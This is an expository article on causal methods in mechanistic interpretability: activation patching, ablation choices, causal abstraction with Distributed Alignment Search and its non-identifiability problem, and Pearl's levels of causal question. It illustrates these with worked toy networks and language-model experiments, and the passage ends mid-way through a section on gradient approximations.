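# Counterfactual Explanation and Intervention Inside Neural Networks: Explaining, Changing and Predicting Behaviour

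## What it means to change a network from the inside

A trained neural network is a long calculation. Anyone with a copy can stop the calculation partway, change one intermediate number and let the rest run as usual. The result is what the output would have been if that number had been different. Researchers run such experiments to explain why a network gave a particular output, to change how it behaves, and to predict what it will do on untested kinds of input.

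Neural networks are more open to experiment than what most sciences study. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedures inside trained networks. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, these researchers know all the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can measure everything exactly, repeat any run perfectly and intervene anywhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that this access does not amount to understanding. Nobody wrote the procedure that a network follows, and it is not obvious how to get from complete knowledge of the arithmetic to predicting and controlling what the network does.

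### The forward pass

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a transformer one by one. A single run from input to output is called a forward pass, and every number or vector the model computes along the way is called an activation.

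The pass begins with a lookup: the model swaps each token for a vector, which is just a list of numbers. From then on it keeps one running vector for each token position, and a stack of layers updates these vectors one layer after another. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, a picture of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer never overwrites the stream. It computes something from it and adds the result:

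stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feedforward block

An attention head moves information between positions. At a given position, it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, uses the weights to mix information from those positions' streams, and adds the mixture to the stream at the given position. The feedforward block works within a single position. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number (a common one turns negative numbers into zero), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The numbers the non-linear function outputs are the activations of individual neurons.

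After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Each component only adds to the stream, so a token's logit is (apart from a rescaling step) a sum with one term for each head and each feedforward block. A researcher can therefore calculate how much any component contributed directly. This direct contribution can be misleading, because later components also use what an earlier head added, and the head's effect through them may be larger than its direct effect or have the opposite sign.

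Researchers often measure an effect by the logit difference, which is the logit, or score, for one answer minus the logit for a rival. After "The capital of France is", they might subtract the logit for "Berlin" from the logit for "Paris". The difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so if the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher, "Paris" is about 7.4 times as probable as "Berlin". A single logit has no absolute scale, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

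### Intervening on an activation

An intervention sets an activation to a chosen value while the rest of the computation runs as usual. The value may be zero, the activation's average over many inputs, or its value on another input. An intervention meant to remove a component's contribution is called an ablation.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use capital cities to illustrate activation patching, the most common procedure. The researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", to which the model answers "Berlin". Finally, the researcher runs the Germany prompt again but replaces one component's activation with its stored value from the France run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carried information on which the answer depends. Ferrando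 and colleagues write the operation as f(x | do(c = h)), which means the output on input x when component c is set to h, regardless of what c would otherwise have computed.

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains his account of intervention, which uses a system of equations, each of which describes how one variable depends on others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. Experimenters in most sciences can only approximate this, with difficulty, but in a network it takes a few lines of code. Everything upstream of the change stays as it was, and the network recomputes everything downstream from the new value.

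A second advantage is that we can run a network on the same input both with and without a change. The philosopher James Woodward remarks that a doctor cannot both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient, which is why medicine compares groups. The two runs of a network have the same input and weights and differ only in the chosen activation, so the second run shows what the change does in that particular case. (Chance comes in only when the model draws its next word at random, after it has computed the logits.) A question about what the output would have been in the same case had one thing been different is called a counterfactual. Pearl puts counterfactuals on the highest of three levels of causal question, above what we can learn by watching and by acting.

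### Changing the input and changing the inside

Some counterfactuals about a network don't require looking inside it. In machine learning, "counterfactual explanation" usually means the kind that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people who face automated decisions under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In their standard example, a system denies a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. The general form is that the system gave one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have given another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

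Many such counterfactuals are true of any one decision. Wachter and colleagues ideally prefer the one that changes the least, but they allow that several different ones may serve the applicant better, since people can change some facts about themselves and not others. They want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argue that none of this requires explaining the system's internal logic. A lender could therefore explain its decisions and keep its trade secrets. They state that their counterfactuals describe how a decision depends on external facts, whereas earlier writers on explanation had mostly tried to convey an algorithm's internal state.

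A counterfactual about the network's internals might be that the same application would have passed if a particular activation had been 0 instead of 2. The applicant can't act on this, but an auditor might use it to find out whether the system infers a proxy for ethnicity from the applicant's name and postcode and then relies on it. Changing the postcode on the form would test this less precisely, because a new postcode alters many intermediate quantities at once. However, an activation of 2 is harder to interpret than an income of £45,000, because someone must first establish what the activation represents.

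### Why one kind of knowledge should have three uses

The idea that connects these experiments to explanation comes from Woodward's *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), which holds that to explain something is to show what it depends on, in a way that could in principle be used to manipulate it. When a gas is heated in a rigid container, its pressure rises. The ideal gas law explains the new pressure because it also gives the pressure the gas would have had at another temperature or volume. The law therefore answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and the answers must describe what would happen under an intervention. A barometer falls as a storm approaches because low air pressure causes both. If someone set the dial to high or low at random and nailed it in place, storms would come as before, so the reading does not explain them.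 A proper intervention on one thing can affect another only by changing the first.

A relationship can pass this test over a limited range and still explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spring, whose pull is proportional to its extension unless it is stretched too far. Within that range, knowing the relationship should help us explain an outcome by showing what would have made it different, control the outcome by showing what to change, and predict what will happen under conditions that have not yet occurred. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that any division of a network into parts should similarly support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. But a relationship that is useful for prediction may not be useful for control. A barometer,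 for example, forecasts storms well but doesn't help prevent them. Woodward's paper deals with repeatable kinds of outcome and sets aside the explanation of single events, where a backup cause may have been able to produce the same result.

### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to work through by hand shows both the method and its main hazard. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, neither of which may be negative. From them it computes two activations and an output:

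h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

output = 2·h1 − h2

Input A is (3, 1), which gives h1 = 4 and h2 = 2, so the output is 8 − 2 = 6. Input B is (1, 0), which gives h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and an output of 1. The table adds three interventions on the run with input A. Its last column shows whether any allowed input would produce the same pair of activations without intervention.

| Run | h1 | h2 | Output | An input that gives this pair |
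|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, untouched | 4 | 2 | 6 | (3, 1) |
| B, untouched | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| A, with h2 set to zero | 4 | 0 | 8 | (2, 2) |
| A, with h2 patched from B | 4 | 1 | 7 | (2.5, 1.5) |
| A, with h1 patched from B | 1 | 2 | 0 | none |

Each intervention shows what the output on input A would have been if one activation had been different. Without the contribution of h2, the output would have been 8. With h2 as it was on input B, it would have been 7, and with h1 as it was on input B, it would have been 0. Patching h1 therefore lowers the output by 6 and patching h2 raises it by 1, which together explain why B's output is 5 lower than A's. The effects add up exactly here only because the output is a weighted sum of the two activations.

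The last row is a problem because the patch combines h1 = 1 with h2 = 2. Each value came from a real input, but no allowed input can produce both. Since x2 is never negative, x1 − x2 is never more than x1 + x2, so h2 never exceeds h1. The patched state therefore lies outside the network's natural range, meaning the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Ordinary inputs that give h1 = 1 have an h2 between 0 and 1 and an output between 1 and 2, never 0.

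The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulability distinguishes interventions that simply set a variable to a value from those that must also be possible in some further sense. The patch is a valid intervention of the first kind, and it correctly shows that the output falls by 2 for every unit taken off h1. But it may not show how the network behaves on real inputs. Suppose that a designer adds a third unit, h3 = max(0, h2 − h1), and adds 10·h3 to the output. On every allowed input h3 is zero, so the enlarged network behaves exactly like the original. But patching h1 from B into A makes h3 equal to 1 and the output 10 instead of 0. The experimenter would have found a powerful mechanism that no input ever activates. Large models have many layers after the point of intervention, and so plenty of room for such units. Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing activations with zeros or noise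 can take a model away from its natural activations and undermine the analysis.

The same small network shows why observation can't replace intervention. Setting h2 to 4 in run A, while holding h1 at 4, lowers the output to 4. But an observer might conclude that h2 raises the output, because when x1 rises from 3 to 5 and x2 stays at 1, h2 rises from 2 to 4 and the output from 6 to 8. As with the barometer and the storm, h2 and the output are correlated because they share a cause, in this case x1, which affects the output through h1.

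Counterfactuals about the input also don't settle what goes on inside a network. Consider a second network with k1 = x1 + 3·x2, k2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and output k1 − k2. It gives the same output as the first network for every allowed input, so any counterfactual like those of Wachter and colleagues that holds for one holds for the other. In both, A's output would have been 8 if x1 had been 5. But setting the second unit to zero on input A changes the first network's output from 6 to 8 and leaves the second network's output at 6, because k2 was already zero. A loan applicant would have no reason to care which network the bank used, but an engineer who wanted to repair it would.

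Prediction can also fail where explanation and control succeed. As long as x1 is at least as large as x2, both networks follow the rule output = x1 + 3·x2. Someone who had tested only such inputs could use the rule to explain every output so far, and to control the output too, since one more unit of x2 adds 3. For the input (1, 3), however, the rule predicts 10 and the network gives 8, because h2 has reached its floor of zero. A person who knew the formula for h2 would have predicted this, which is the best argument for looking inside a network. But that person knows the whole network, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model, where an experiment typically covers a few components on a narrow set of inputs. An intervention can change an output through a state that never otherwise occurs, and a rule that explains and controls every case so far can still fail on the next,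 so each piece of evidence should be judged by whether it tested explanation, control or prediction.

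## Theory: when an internal causal model supports counterfactual claims

Changing an activation and rerunning a network shows what the output would have been, for example 8 if h2 had been 0 instead of 2. But people usually ask about concepts, such as whether the network would have answered differently if it had treated a price as being under a limit. Answering that requires showing which part of the activations represents "the price is under the limit" and that the network uses it that way. Causal abstraction is a theory of when claims of this kind are true.

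Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. Someone could know all of a network's arithmetic and still not understand it, so they look for a short algorithm in familiar terms that is faithful to what happens inside the network. They compare this to studying the weather or an economy, where researchers group a huge number of small variables into a few large ones. In a network, researchers have exact access to the small variables, so a test can clearly show that a proposed grouping is wrong.

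### Matching a small causal model to a network

Suppose that someone gives a language model a price and two bounds, and asks whether the price lies between them. One hypothesis is that the network makes two comparisons and combines them:

lower = true if the price is at least the lower bound, otherwise false

upper = true if the price is at most the upper bound, otherwise false

answer = yes if lower and upper are both true, otherwise no

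This is a causal model as Geiger and colleagues define it. It has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism that computes each variable from the others. We can intervene by setting *upper* to true whatever the price is, and then work out the resulting answer. The network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and layers as its mechanisms. We want to know whether the three-line model is a simplification of the network.

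To compare the small model with the network, we need to say which activations stand for *lower* and which for *upper*. In the simplest arrangement, each variable has its own group of neurons and a rule for reading its value from them. The small model is then an abstraction of the network if every intervention the comparison allows changes the network's answer exactly as the matching intervention changes the small model's answer. For example, setting the *upper* neurons to values that mean "true" must have the same effect on the network's answer as setting *upper* to true has on the small model's.

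In real networks, one neuron often takes part in several concepts, and one concept is often spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to handle this by allowing a change of coordinates first. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) writes this change as a function φ, called the alignment map. It turns the vector h of all activations in a layer into a vector φ(h) of the same length, and its inverse φ⁻¹ recovers h exactly. The variables of the small model are then assigned to coordinates of φ(h) instead of neurons, with some coordinates left unassigned.

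### Interchange interventions on the price model

In practice, researchers test an alignment with interchange interventions, which are activation patches scored against the causal model's predictions. For example, the base case might have bounds of 5 and 10 and a price of 12, so *lower* is true, *upper* is false and the correct answer is no. The source case might have bounds of 5 and 15 and the same price, so both variables are true and the correct answer is yes.

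Let h_b and h_s be the activations that the base and source prompts produce at a chosen layer. The experimenter converts both vectors with φ, replaces the *upper* coordinates of φ(h_b) with those of φ(h_s), converts the result back with φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network. She makes the matching change in the causal model by running the base case with *upper* set to true, its value in the source case. *Lower* is still true, so the causal model predicts yes. If the network also answers yes, the pair counts as a success, even though yes is the wrong answer to the base prompt, which still gives 10 as the upper bound.

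One such pair is weak evidence because the source prompt's own answer is also yes. The network would pass even if the swapped coordinates held the final answer rather than the upper bound. Other pairs can distinguish these two hypotheses, as the table shows.

| Base case | Source case | Prediction after swapping *upper* | Result if the coordinates hold the finished answer | Result if the coordinates have no effect |
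|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10, price 12: no | 5 to 15, price 12: yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 to 10, price 3: no | 5 to 15, price 12: yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 to 10, price 7: yes | 5 to 10, price 3: no | yes | no | yes |
| 5 to 10, price 7: yes | 5 to 10, price 12: no | no | no | yes |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. On the four pairs above, coordinates that carried *upper* would score 100%, while coordinates that held the finished answer or did nothing would score 50%. The score depends on the choice of pairs. With only the first and last rows, coordinates that held the finished answer would also score 100%. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the pairs so that the swap changed the predicted output half of the time, which prevents coordinates that do nothing from scoring well.

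### Distributed Alignment Search

Nobody knows in advance which coordinates to swap. Distributed Alignment Search, a method that Geiger developed with another group of co-authors, learns them from examples. It adjusts φ to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = − Σₙ log p(yₙ | bₙ, swap from sₙ through φ)

The sum runs over many training pairs, numbered by n. Each pair has a base input bₙ and a source input sₙ, and yₙ is the answer the causal model predicts after the swap. The network assigns probability p to yₙ when it runs on bₙ with the chosen variable's coordinates taken from its run on sₙ. A pair adds nothing to the loss if p is 1, about 0.69 if p is 0.5, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. Gradient descent changes φ to reduce the total, while the network's weights stay fixed.

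In the original version of the method, φ multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates or reflects the space and leaves all lengths and angles alone. The researcher decides beforehand how many coordinates, k, the variable gets. Swapping k coordinates of Wh and then undoing the rotation comes to

h_new = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

where P projects a vector onto a k-dimensional subspace, meaning that it keeps the part of the vector that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. The new state therefore agrees with the source inside the subspace and with the base outside it. Training chooses the subspace.

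If a layer with two neurons encodes a variable as their sum, the right subspace is the line along which both neurons increase equally. Suppose the base state is h_b = (3, 1) and the source state is h_s = (5, 5). Projecting the difference h_s − h_b = (2, 4) onto that line gives (3, 3), so the new state is (6, 4). Its sum is 10, as in the source, and the difference between its neurons is 2, as in the base. Swapping only one neuron would have given a sum of 6 or 8, which matches neither the base's sum of 4 nor the source's sum of 10.

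The method checks only the network's final answers, and φ is trained to make those answers match the causal model's. A low loss can therefore result from φ's flexibility, which is a major concern if φ can be any function. Researchers nevertheless usually treat a low loss as sufficient evidence that the network implements the causal model.

### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms for the same task if the map φ is unrestricted. Every such algorithm counts as an abstraction of every network that performs the task, because for each pair some φ gives perfect results on all interchange interventions.

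Sutter and colleagues assume that the possible inputs are countable, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of all finite texts. Different inputs must give different activations at every layer, and at every layer some setting of the activations must produce each possible answer. The network must be large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron in a suitable order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. Finally, the network must answer every input correctly. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are mild. They prove that in transformers with random weights, different inputs almost surely give different activations, if one ignores computer rounding.

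The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Since the prompts are countable, only countably many activation vectors can arise at a given layer, even after swaps in earlier layers. The real numbers are uncountable, so φ can give each of these vectors a unique number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole vector and therefore the prompt, which determines *lower*, *upper* and the answer. The coordinate for *upper* encodes the value of *upper* only because it encodes the whole activation vector.

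An interchange intervention combines codes from different runs, for instance the source's code in the *upper* coordinate and the base's code in the others. No run without an intervention produces this combination, so the proof can define φ⁻¹ to map it to any activation vector not already in use. The codes determine the causal model's answer, which is yes in the price example. Uncountably many activation vectors make the rest of the network answer yes, so an unused one is always available, and the proof defines φ⁻¹ to return it. The swap then succeeds, and the same construction works for every other swap. The comparison of prices with bounds is built entirely into the definition of φ, and the network contributes only its ability to output yes or no.

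### What the experiments found

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from examples, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, using both orthogonal matrices and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. Their main test on language models was a name-completion task, with prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The causal model's one internal variable was whether the giver was named first or second.

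Sutter and colleagues ran this test on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only models with 160 million parameters or more learn the task. Yet the non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained, randomly initialised models of every size, none of which could do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network answers correctly, so this finding is separate and in some ways more troubling. The largest model begins to do the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage before and after. When the experiment was repeated on five other training runs of that model, the search for a good map failed in one.

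A further experiment had a known right answer. It used a task with three equality tests, which we can call A, B and C, and two algorithms that always give the same output:

And-Or-And: (A and B) or (B and C)

And-Or: B and (A or C)

Sutter and colleagues trained one small network to hold the two intermediate results of And-Or-And in its second layer, and another to hold those of And-Or. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored about 100% on each network, while the wrong one scored about 75% on the And-Or-And network and about 65% on the And-Or network. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored at or near 100% on both networks, so an investigator using these maps would have found support for an algorithm that the network was not using.

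The learned maps did not always succeed. Sutter and colleagues also studied a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and checks whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They tested an algorithm that copies the first vector into an internal variable, and all their maps stayed near 50%. When they cut the training set from 1,280,000 examples to 1,000, a non-linear map reached over 99% on those 1,000 examples, so they suspect that the maps were too small to fit the complicated function that the proof describes. A low score may therefore reflect the size of the map as well as the contents of the network.

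### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps. These block the construction in the proof because, once P is fixed, the formula for h_new determines the result of every swap, so nobody can choose a convenient activation vector separately for each combination. The evidence also somewhat favours linear maps. They distinguished the And-Or network from the And-Or-And network, and on the largest Pythia model their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

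The restriction to linear maps rests on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. Sutter and colleagues list several findings against it, including that language models place the days of the week on a circle. A linear map can still handle a circle, because the circle lies in a plane and the swap can exchange the whole plane. But a network might encode some variable in a way that no subspace captures, and a linear search would then miss a real mechanism. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can partly learn the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for the name task but say that they cannot give a formal reason.

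Another way to limit φ is to penalise its complexity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply criteria from the philosophy of science to interpretability. One is that an explanation should be hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of the logarithm of its accuracy minus a measure of its complexity. A map that fits And-Or and And-Or-And equally well goes against the spirit of this criterion, since one can swap the algorithms without losing accuracy. It is hard to say how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers debated the same trade-off for probes, small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, and never settled it.

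### Testing the map on new inputs

A second reply is to count an alignment only if it works on inputs that were not used to find it, since a map that memorises its training pairs should fail on other inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction between accuracy, which is fit to the data available when someone devised an explanation, and fruitfulness, which is success on data that were not available then.

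Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. In their main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they used different names for training and testing, they found no alignment for the randomly initialised model, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map reasonably well. The 100% score on random models therefore seems to have depended on familiar names, and the stricter test with new names distinguished a network that does the task from one that does not.

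New examples of the same kind are evidently too weak a test. In the experiment on pairs of vectors, the test examples were freshly drawn, yet the non-linear maps still scored over 80% on randomly initialised networks. The new inputs should differ in whatever respect the map might have memorised, which researchers have to guess. Testing on such inputs doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem's map works on every input. It only makes it less likely that a map someone has actually trained is of that kind. The test also hasn't been shown to distinguish between algorithms. Changing the names distinguished a trained model from a random one, but nobody in this work tried to use the test to distinguish And-Or from And-Or-And.

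### Pearl's three levels

Suppose that a map has passed such tests. We might still ask whether interchange interventions establish counterfactuals at all. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most interpretability research does not, and they use Pearl's three levels of causal question to say why. For the price task, the levels look like this:

| Level | What it asks | Example |
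|---|---|---|
| Association | Do two things go together? | Do activations at this layer differ between prices above and below the upper bound? |
| Intervention | Does changing one thing change another? | Does replacing these activations make the network answer yes more often, averaged over prompts? |
| Counterfactual | In this particular case, would the change have made a difference? | With bounds of 5 and 10 and a price of 12, would the network have answered yes if these activations had been different? |

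Evidence from one level is not in general enough to answer a question at a higher level. A probe may decode the upper-bound comparison from a layer almost perfectly even though no later part of the network uses it. An average effect may also hide effects on individual prompts. For example, a change may turn no into yes on half of the prompts and yes into no on the other half, leaving the overall share of yes answers the same.

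Joshi and colleagues illustrate the counterfactual level with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The question is what the model would have output if its layer-5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method answers such questions in three steps. Abduction uses everything observed about the case to infer the background factors behind the outcome. Action sets the chosen variable to its new value. Prediction works out the result while keeping the background factors as inferred. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary activation patching performs only the action and lacks the structural model needed for the other two steps, so they place it at the level of intervention. They also place Distributed Alignment Search at that level, because it tests whether a pattern holds across many pairs of inputs.

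To see how common the mismatch is, they collected 186 claims from 50 papers and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, classify each claim by the level its method could support and the level its wording suggested. By this count, 150 claims rested on methods at the level of intervention, and nearly all the others rested on methods at the level of association. The wording suggested a higher level than the method could support in 53.5% of the claims.

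This last figure reflects wording more than evidence. Under the coding rules, verbs such as "encodes" and "computes" count as counterfactual, though many researchers use "encodes" loosely to mean that a probe can detect something. The share falls to 47% if certain stock phrases are read as mere convention. Seven language models that classified the same claims agreed moderately, scoring 0.66 on the method's level and 0.56 on the wording's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as a sign that the findings are untrustworthy.

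### Counterfactuals about activations and about concepts

The argument that patching falls short of counterfactuals is less convincing for a neural network than for a patient. A doctor who asks whether a patient would have recovered without the drug must guess at the patient's constitution and many other unmeasured factors, which is why abduction is difficult. In a network's forward pass, the input and the weights determine every activation, and both are known. (If the model samples its words at random, one must also reuse the same random draws.) Joshi and colleagues ask what, beyond the recorded activations, led from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Paris". The weights did, and anyone with a copy of the model has them.

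So all three of Pearl's steps can be carried out on raw activations. Abduction means keeping the same input and weights, action is the patch, and prediction is the rest of the forward pass. The structural model that Joshi and colleagues ask for is the network itself. The small network's output of 8 with h2 set to zero was therefore a full counterfactual, obtained by calculation alone. Joshi and colleagues' coding rules also class patching as counterfactual when a claim concerns one particular prompt. Many studies compute these single-case answers but publish only the average, so they have third-level evidence even when the published number is not itself a third-level result.

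Anyone asking a counterfactual question must still specify what stays the same. After a patch to one attention head, the residual stream still carries all the information that other components have written to it, so the experiment shows what would have happened if that head alone had been different. Finding out whether the output would have changed if the network had lacked the information altogether requires a different intervention.

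Counterfactual claims about concepts need evidence from more than one prompt. For example, one might claim that, with bounds of 5 and 10 and a price of 12, the network would have answered yes if it had represented the price as being within the upper bound. This combines two claims. The first is that the network answers yes when its activations are h_new, which a single run settles. The second is that h_new is the state in which *upper* has become true and everything else is unchanged. Rerunning the prompt cannot establish the second claim because it depends on the alignment map, which is supported by results on other inputs and by the failure of rival maps.

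In the And-Or example, suppose A, B and C are all true, so the output is true, and we ask whether the network needed each of its intermediate results. Under And-Or, it needed both, because setting either B or "A or C" to false makes the output false. Under And-Or-And, it needed neither, because if "A and B" becomes false, "B and C" still makes the output true, and vice versa. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted the same network almost perfectly, so someone could report that every intermediate result was necessary, or that none was, and support either report with interventions that came out as predicted. Each intervention would be a correct calculation about activations, but at most one of the reports would describe how the network works.

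Joshi and colleagues' position is strongest on what they call identifiability. They argue that even evidence from the right level usually narrows the possibilities only to a class of hypotheses that the tests so far cannot tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Researchers have found the same problem without using any unusual maps, since several circuits can fit one small network equally well. The remedy is to find an intervention for which the remaining hypotheses predict different results, such as those in the second and third rows of the price table, which distinguish *upper* from the finished answer.

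A simple test of this kind for a claim about a single prompt is to vary the source. Many prompts make *upper* true, such as one with bounds of 5 and 20 and a price of 11, or one with bounds of 40 and 90 and a price of 62. If the swapped coordinates carry only *upper*, all of these sources should have the same effect on the base prompt. If some produce yes and others no, the coordinates also carry something else, and the claim about the upper bound fails even though every separate run was exact. If all of them agree, the claim is better supported for prompts of this form. Using the variable to predict answers to a new kind of question would require the map to hold there too, which reruns on the old prompts can't test.

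## Locating a mechanism by patching and ablation

Interchange interventions test an already proposed causal model. Most studies begin without one, so researchers must first find which of a network's components affect the behaviour, usually by patching them one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure and its pitfalls in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

### The standard experiment

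The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the altered prompt, Mary is the giver, so the model should complete it with "John". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.

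She patches activations from the clean run into the altered run, one component at a time, and measures the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" after each patch. She averages the results over many pairs of prompts. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so testing each head separately at every position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs.

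The model is surer of some answers than of others, so researchers often rescale the logit difference (LD) to make prompts comparable:

share restored = (LD patched − LD altered) / (LD clean − LD altered)

A share of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 on the clean prompt and −3.4 on the altered one, and patching one head raises the altered prompt's logit difference to −1.3. The head then restores (−1.3 + 3.4) / (3.6 + 3.4) = 2.1 / 7.0, or 30%.

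The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark, while patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates components that process the language. Neither experiment would find a component that only registers that the answer is a place, because it does the same thing on all three prompts.

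The apparent effect of a patch also depends on how it is measured. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so Heimersheim and Nanda mostly trust the logit difference. But the altered run strongly favours the wrong name, so on this measure a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial recovery by lowering that name's logit. They therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

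### Whether a component is needed or enough

The patch can also go the other way. Putting a clean activation into the altered run tests whether the component is enough to bring back the right answer. Putting an altered activation into the clean run tests whether the component is needed to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising, and they warn that the results can differ completely. Suppose that the answer depends on two components, A and B, and that the experimenter patches only A:

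| How the answer depends on A and B | Clean A put into the altered run | Altered A put into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both must be right | No effect, because B is still wrong | The answer is lost |
| Either one will do | The answer comes back | No effect, because B is still right |

A patch with no effect in one direction therefore doesn't show that the component is irrelevant. A component that restores the behaviour by itself may also be only part of the mechanism. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the next position and a neuron that responds to the two words together. If both words have been altered, restoring the neuron brings back the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the earlier head's output. Restoring only the head doesn't bring back the answer, because the neuron still receives no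 information about "Peace".

### What to put in place of an activation

Patching needs a well-matched second prompt, which can be hard to write for less regular tasks. Ablation methods mostly don't need one. Li and Janson (2024) compare these methods in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and add a new one, listed last in this table.

| Method | Replacement value | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
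| Zero | Zero | Later layers may rely on the component's usual average |
| Mean | The average over many prompts | Possibly no prompt produces it |
| Resample | The value on another prompt picked at random | It brings in that prompt's content |
| Noise | The value after adding random noise to the input | Results depend heavily on the amount of noise |
| Counterfactual | The value on a matched prompt without the key information | Someone has to design the match for every task |
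| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | It has to be trained for each component and task |

Li and Janson argue that replacing a component's activation can do harm both by deleting information that later layers needed and by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion reflects what the component was contributing. Spoofing might occur when a resampled activation leads the model to treat the prompt as a different one, or when it contradicts what other components have computed.

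Optimal ablation is meant to isolate the damage caused by losing a component's information. It replaces the component's output with a single constant for every prompt, using gradient descent to search for the constant that keeps the model's output as close as possible to the original on average. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement that carries no information about the prompt can do less damage. They conclude that any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation is spoofing, which means that the inserted value caused it. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, optimal ablation of the median component in GPT-2 small did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage the older methods measured came from the value they inserted.

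*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why zero can be such a bad choice. The researchers studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and in each they found one or two neurons that account for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Suppose that such a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. The neutral value is the midpoint, 4. Setting the neuron to zero moves it twice as far from neutral as the false statement does, so its signal is not removed. Ahmad and colleagues call the position on this scale a dose, and point out that with zero or mean ablation the dose depends on the data rather than on the researcher's choice.

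### Single connections and gradient shortcuts

Patching a component's output changes what every later component receives. To find out which later component matters, researchers use path patching, which sends the replacement value to one chosen component and the original value to the others. Unlike ordinary patching, this can distinguish a head that affects the output only through a second head from one that affects the output directly while the second head amplifies or dampens its signal.

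Testing every component or connection this way takes one run each, which is too slow for large models. A gradient gives an approximation:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − current activation) · gradient of the logit difference

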